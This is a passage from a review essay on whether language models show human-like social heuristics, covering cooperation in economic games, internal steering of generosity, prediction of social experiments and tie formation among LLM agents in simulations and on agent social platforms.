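| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
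| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

The Claude comparison is the best in this table because it uses the same model with one setting changed, while the other pairs also differ in their training. It shows only a small effect. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, so cooperation is not a general default of models that answer directly.

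The GPT-4o experiment also kept the model the same and showed a large effect, but the steps may have pushed the model towards keeping its points. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, so they may reflect how it usually approaches such problems. Li and Shirado also reduced cooperation by asking GPT-4o to "consider the outcomes and respond again", but that request could easily suggest that the first answer was wrong.

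Li and Shirado compare these results with Rand's hypothesis that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. The human evidence is mixed. The 21 teams that repeated one of Rand's experiments found no overall effect of time pressure. Li and Shirado also cite an experiment by Capraro and Cococcioni in which extreme time pressure made people more selfish.

Even if the human effect were well established, a model that answers without written reasoning would not be using intuition in Rand's sense. Time pressure cuts a person's thinking short, whereas a model that answers directly still completes its normal calculation for the next word, which may already take the payoffs into account. Written reasoning adds text that influences the final answer. If that text is mostly about payoffs, it makes a selfish answer more likely, without the model having to overcome a cooperative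 impulse.

Rand traces people's cooperative default to daily life, but Li and Shirado suggest that models acquire theirs at least partly through reinforcement learning, because human raters prefer cooperative answers. If so, the most human-looking part of the result comes at least partly from post-training. Testing base models would have helped to check this, but Li and Shirado did not test any.

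Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, raise the same possibility for heuristics in general. In one of their tests, a coin collector has to give a museum one of two identical coins, one owned for two years and the other found that day. People kept the coin owned longer in 34 of 40 cases, and ChatGPT did so in 37 of 40. People mostly explained this by attachment or nostalgia. ChatGPT had never owned a coin, but its most common reason was sentimental value.

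Suri and colleagues suggest that patterns in language may be enough to produce such choices in a model, while in people the same words trigger feelings or a wish to save effort. They also consider that language may partly drive the heuristics in people too, or that models may form abstract concepts similar to people's. We cannot tell which explanation is right only from seeing that models and people make the same choices.

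### Changing choices from inside the model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the cause of its choices in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. The model gave 49% on average when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when the prompt described it as selfish. When the prompt used neither word, it gave 46%, well above the human average of about 28%.

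The researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify 2,048 features of the model's internal activity that differed consistently between the two prompts. They combined the most relevant features into a single adjustment. Under a neutral prompt, adding this adjustment to the model's activity made the model more generous, and subtracting it made the model less generous.

The same adjustment worked in other games. In the Trust Game, where a player invests money with a partner who may or may not return some of it, the model invested 16% of its money without the adjustment, 43% with it added and 3% with it subtracted. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment did not simply make the model prefer larger numbers.

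This is strong evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in several social choices, but it is less clear what they represent. Zhang and colleagues found them by changing the words "generous" and "selfish", so the features may represent the character the model is playing more than a habit of its own.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that models give spontaneously and become greedy when they reason. Most features linked to fairness were more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Such reasoning-related features also influenced giving much more than those linked to quicker judgements. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not mean the model has two systems of thought like those proposed for people.

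Other work has found similar internal controls. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), strengthening a model's internal direction for altruism raised giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Strongly suppressing that direction also increased giving, so selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) developed ways to find and modify the internal effects of social variables in the same game, such as the effect of changing a character from male to female.

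Zhang and colleagues studied only a finished assistant, so they could not tell which stage of training produced the features. Yahia and colleagues examined this question for stereotypes by transferring internal activity between base models and their post-trained versions in three model families. They found that largely the same parts of the model contribute to stereotyped preferences before and after post-training. Generosity may depend more on post-training, which rewards helpful and cooperative answers much more directly than it rewards or penalises most stereotypes.

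## Do the habits carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

A model that has internalised a social heuristic should use it in situations that its training text does not cover. Rand similarly hypothesised that people carry cooperation from daily life into one-off games with strangers. Most experiments on models have used familiar material, such as a textbook phenomenon, a famous game or a list of labelled candidates. Some researchers have used less familiar tasks, and which habits persisted depended on what they changed.

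### Degrees of novelty

The smallest change to a known experiment is to reword it and keep its rules. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, for example, called the options in a Prisoner's Dilemma green and brown. If a model behaves the same way after the rewording, its behaviour did not depend on the usual terms, but it may still have recognised the game from its payoffs.

Changing a task's rules is a stronger test, because a remembered result may no longer apply. If a model's choices change with the rules in the way people's do, the model is using something more general than a memorised answer. As Barrie and Törnberg noted, a researcher who changes the rules also needs new human data.

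Researchers can also use experiments whose results were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. The model cannot have read these results, which rules out data leakage in the narrow sense. But it may have read about many similar experiments, so success shows that it can generalise from them.

Open-ended situations differ most from the usual experiments. Nobody gives the agent a list or asks it to choose, so it has to decide whether to contact anyone at all. A habit that appears here does not depend on the agent being asked to choose. But the researcher has less control over who meets whom, so it is harder to tell whether the agent preferred certain contacts or just had more opportunity to meet them.

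### Predicting unpublished experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample in each group, and used the difference between the groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

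Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues report in the later version of their paper, published in *Nature* (2026), that many of these studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of such work, reports that GPT-4 also predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in unpublished studies. Recall of published results therefore cannot fully explain GPT-4's predictions.

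The correlation does not show that the predicted effects were the right size, because it would still be 0.85 if every prediction were twice as large. The result is therefore compatible with the exaggeration that Chang and colleagues found in political friendships.

GPT-4's task here was also to forecast, which does not show how it would choose for itself. Models' forecasts can differ from their choices, as they did in Saponara and colleagues' task about sharing points.

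In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments to train and test Qwen2.5-14B. After the training, its predictions for studies it had not seen were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's. Ordinary training had therefore not fully taught the original model to answer as people do. It either lacked some of the relevant knowledge or did not use it by default.

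### Newly constructed games

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) starts from a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus if it is exactly one less than the other player's request. Someone who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. A player's request is therefore a clue to how many steps ahead they are thinking.

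Manning and Horton wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning, then used fewer than 200 human choices to find the mixture that made GPT-4o's answers most like people's. In four new games with other ranges of numbers, this mixture reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without instructions. Prompts based on historical figures, personality types or particular numbers sometimes fitted one version of the game but failed in others.

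For a larger test, they generated 883,320 games by combining different ranges, bonuses and ways of dividing the money. Some games rewarded cooperation, while in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. The mixture, which they had finalized months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

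Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that uninstructed GPT-4o predicted people's choices slightly worse than the equilibrium did. The comparison is rough because both ratios are averages over many games, but it gives no sign that uninstructed GPT-4o played unfamiliar games as people do.

The improved results show that the model could apply a way of reasoning described to it, even in games whose rules it had almost certainly never seen. But the researchers supplied the description, and human data determined the mixture, much as people's earlier choices restored variety in Saponara and colleagues' experiment. These games also test strategic reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whom a model would befriend.

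Researchers could use the same games to test whether a model can predict people's behavior without behaving that way itself. They could ask a model to predict how people play each game, ask a fresh copy to play for itself, and compare both sets of answers with people's choices. If the predictions matched people's choices but the copy's own play did not, the model would know how people behave without sharing their habits.

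### Choosing collaborators

Agents that work together have a practical reason to prefer some partners. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used 100 agents that either answered questions from scattered pieces of evidence or debated which answer was right. The agents were of two types, which differed in their language model or their role. At each step, a program paired a sender with a recipient. The sender wrote a message to persuade the recipient to connect, and the recipient decided how much communication to accept, measured by text length, extra rounds and reasoning effort.

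Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured an agent type's influence by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received. The stronger model usually had more influence, for example when GPT-4.1 competed with GPT-4.1 Mini. But an agent's role could give the weaker model more influence. Agents that explained an answer had more influence than agents that verified it, and agents that argued for a position had more than those that argued against it. These advantages generally persisted when the explainers and proponents ran on a weaker Gemini model than the verifiers and opponents.

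Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe the result as preferential attachment that emerges from the agents' own decisions, but their protocol builds in part of it. The program picks senders from each type roughly in proportion to how much communication that type has already sent, with a small adjustment that keeps less prominent types from disappearing. It picks recipients by a similar rule. A type that has sent three quarters of all communication so far will therefore supply about three quarters of the next senders, and it will keep sending more than the others even if recipients treat everyone alike.

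The selection rule treats both types the same at the start, so it cannot explain why explainers generally ended up ahead of verifiers. That advantage must come from what the agents wrote or how the recipients responded. But the rule can preserve and enlarge a small early lead. Rerunning the experiment with senders and recipients chosen at random would show how much concentration the agents produce themselves.

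Even that concentration need not reflect a social heuristic such as following the crowd. An explanation may be more useful to a recipient than a verification, so the concentration may come from choosing useful collaborators.

### Fifty agents without a task

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, removed both the task and the list. They put 50 agents, all running on Qwen3.5-122B, into a closed online world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each agent had a fixed character description and a memory that it wrote itself, but no goal, role or assigned contacts. An agent became active when it received a notification or after half an hour without activity, and could then read, post, reply, update its memory or stop.

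The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. The runs differed only because the model's word choice is partly random, which also changed the timing of the agents' turns. Comparing the runs shows which patterns come from the set-up and which are accidents of a single run.

Two agents counted as in contact during an hour if either one messaged, mentioned or read the other. Almost all agents had contact with others in the first hours, but most pairs soon lost touch. Each hour, a pair in the early stage of contact had a 56.5% chance of losing touch, and a pair that had lost touch had a 1.4% chance of resuming contact. Alisch and colleagues defined a lasting pair as one with contact in at least seven consecutive hours. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs met this definition, or about three lasting partners per agent.

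The resulting networks had several features of human ones. They were more clustered than random networks but had only slightly longer paths between agents, which made them small-world networks. They divided into communities about as clearly as human social networks typically do. In private messages, 82% of links ran in both directions.

These similarities are weaker evidence of human habits than they seem. Reading a post counted as contact, so three agents that read one another's posts in the same group formed a triangle even if none of them preferred to connect with friends of friends. The high rate of replies may come from post-training, which teaches models to answer when someone writes to them.

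The same 23 pairs formed lasting ties in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected by chance if each agent had kept the same number of partners. Something about the characters therefore drew particular agents together, but it was mostly not similarity. Agents were no more likely to connect with others from their own region, and connected agents had only weakly similar personalities. Differences on personality tests did not predict which pairs would last, and similar character descriptions mattered only slightly.

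The messages two agents wrote when they first met better predicted whether they would become a lasting pair. The researchers ran the messages through other language models and used the models' internal activity to score the emotions and traits they expressed. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate. For traits, the figure was 1.30. But these scores barely improved predictions that already accounted for how much the two agents had talked in those hours.

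### Labels in a list and impressions from conversation

The lack of homophily contrasts with experiments in which models choose from a list. Differences in the attributes studied don't fully explain this, because Papachristou and Yuan found that models favoured candidates from the same part of the United States. Alisch and colleagues suggest that models given a list of labelled candidates choose by the labels, whereas agents that meet in conversation respond to what the others say. If so, the list experiments may be a poor guide to whom agents will contact without a list.

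The agents may still have preferred others from their own region but been unable to identify them. Each agent's character description was in its own prompt, so the others could learn where it was from only through what it wrote. Among people, regional homophily also depends heavily on meeting neighbours, and the agents in this online world had no neighbours.

One test would be to show each agent's region and politics on a public profile in some runs but not others. If homophily appeared only in the runs with profiles, the agents in the other runs would have had the preference but lacked the information to act on it. If it appeared in neither set of runs, the earlier results would more likely have come from having agents choose from a list.

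### The same world with other models and characters

Alisch and colleagues also changed the language model and the set of character descriptions. The table's first row shows the original set-up, and its last column gives the share of an agent's lasting contact that went to its closest partner.

| Model | Characters | Runs | Lasting partners per agent | Share with closest partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
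| Qwen3.5-122B | Nemotron | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Nemotron | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Nemotron | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Nemotron | 1 | 39 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | PersonaHub | 5 | about 5 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Anthology | 5 | about 5 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 13 | 25% |

Not every model's agents narrowed their contacts to a few lasting partners. Gemini agents kept up contact with 39 of the 49 others, but this may not mean they were more sociable. An agent that reads the public feed every hour can have dozens of lasting partners without writing to any of them, and Alisch and colleagues describe the Gemini agents' engagement as shallow.

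Only the original set-up showed a tendency for particular pairs to form again. With Llama 4 Scout, no pair became lasting in four or more of the ten runs, though chance would have produced about two such pairs. The other collections of characters also had no more repeated pairs than expected by chance, but five runs would have been too few to detect even the original effect.

First impressions transferred somewhat better. With the PersonaHub and Anthology characters, and in the single run with GLM-4.5-Air, pairs that expressed similar and strong emotions at first contact were more likely to last. This effect did not appear with the Twin-2K-500 characters or across the ten Llama runs. The patterns would probably be more consistent if they came from human habits recorded in text that all the models had learned from.

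An agent's history after training can also change its behaviour about as much as its assigned personality does. When the researchers gave agents the memory of a strongly authoritarian character, the agents' results on a set of behavioural tests moved about 60% of the way towards that character's. Swapping the character description instead had nearly the same effect. All 20 comparisons used the same authoritarian character, so other memories might have a weaker influence.

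### Popularity on real platforms

Two public platforms, Chirper and Moltbook, provide evidence on a much larger scale. Chirper resembles X. People write a short description of each agent, and the platform runs the agents on a pool of language models (*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*). Moltbook is a discussion site where agents post and comment. Hou and Ji (2026) warn in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* that people design these agents and write their prompts, so some patterns may reflect human instructions or the design of the site.

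Attention on Moltbook is highly concentrated. Hou and Ji analysed replies among 17,417 accounts in early February 2026 and found that the top 10% received nearly half of all interactions. *Form Without Function* (2026) measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and approaches 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.935 for karma, the site's approval points, and 0.779 for posts, more unequal than on any of the human platforms in the comparison. *MoltGraph* (2026), a 30-day dataset, also shows a few accounts with very many links, but a pure power law fits the distribution poorly.

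*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 32,000 agents on Chirper and found that the network also has a minority of highly connected accounts. Unlike typical human networks, though, Chirper has an unusually large number of accounts with 10 to 25 links. Earlier researchers had seen similar spikes on human platforms and attributed them to automated accounts.

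But Chirper depends less on its most central accounts than a human network does. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Mastodon, a similar platform used mainly by people. Removing the most central 5% of accounts reduced the clustering coefficient from 0.149 to 0.001 on Mastodon, but only from 0.095 to 0.060 on Chirper.

Concentration therefore appears even when agents are not given a list of candidates and their connection counts, though its degree varies widely. This does not show that agents prefer popular accounts. Chirper agents can request a list of trending posts, which shows them popular accounts more often, much as Zhang and Krishnamurthy's program did. Very active accounts also give others more to reply to. To measure the preference, researchers would need to know which accounts each agent saw before it chose.

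### Returning attention

Reciprocity varies even more between settings. On Chirper, 43% of follows are mutual, which Hashemi and Macy describe as similar to human networks. On Moltbook, only 20% of reply links are mutual, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). *Form Without Function* cites a range of 30% to 60% for interactions on Reddit, so Moltbook is less reciprocal than the human site it most resembles. In Alisch and colleagues' world, reciprocity in private messages was 82%.

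The type of link could explain much of this variation. A private message is addressed to one agent and invites an answer, while a comment in a busy discussion may not need one. Models, characters and notifications also differed between the three settings. Nothing so far suggests a general habit of returning attention that is about equally strong in every setting.

### Friends of friends

The evidence on triadic closure is inconsistent. Hou and Ji found more clustering on Moltbook than in nearly all the human networks they compared it with, and *MoltGraph* also reports high clustering. But *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports low clustering and long paths between agents. Hou and Ji's own results are also hard to reconcile, because when they separately counted three-agent patterns, they found fewer closed triangles than in comparable random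 networks.

Zhu and colleagues found less clustering on Chirper than on Mastodon, while Hashemi and Macy found similar clustering to Twitter's and less than Facebook's. Zhu and colleagues also found that 76% of Chirper accounts could all reach one another by following links, compared with 26% on Mastodon. Sampling probably contributed to this gap, because the researchers found many Chirper accounts by following links from other accounts but took Mastodon users from a public timeline.

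Even consistent clustering would not show that agents seek out friends of friends. Agents that discuss the same topics will often form triangles anyway, as similar people did in Kilaru and colleagues' networks. Papachristou and Yuan also gave models a count of shared contacts in the prompt, and an agent on a platform may never look for that information.

### Similarity without labels

Chirper agents tend to follow similar agents, but the similarity is mostly in what they write about. Hashemi and Macy found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow accounts with similar posts. They measured similarity at the moment of following, so agents growing more alike afterwards cannot explain the result. However, Chirper agents can search for posts by keyword. An agent that searches for cats will mostly find others that write about cats, whether or not it prefers similar agents.

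Whether agents show more political homophily than people depends on the measure. Hashemi and Macy classified 1,678 agents as liberal and 310 as conservative from their posts. Links between the two groups were 0.34 times as common as chance would predict from the groups' sizes, compared with 0.53 in human networks, which suggests stronger homophily among the agents. But the agents' assortativity coefficient was 0.13, far below the human figure of 0.58.

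Both figures can be right if conservative agents had few links of any kind. A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that liberals were 84% of the agents but accounted for about 95% of the link ends. On this estimate, links between the camps were rare mainly because conservatives had few links at all, and around four fifths of those links joined them to liberals.

A third measure, polarisation, was higher on Chirper than in human networks (0.78 compared with 0.33 to 0.42), so politics still mattered. But Chirper was far less divided than Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, which separated almost completely. Their prompt labelled each candidate's politics, while Chirper agents had to infer one another's politics from posts about many subjects.
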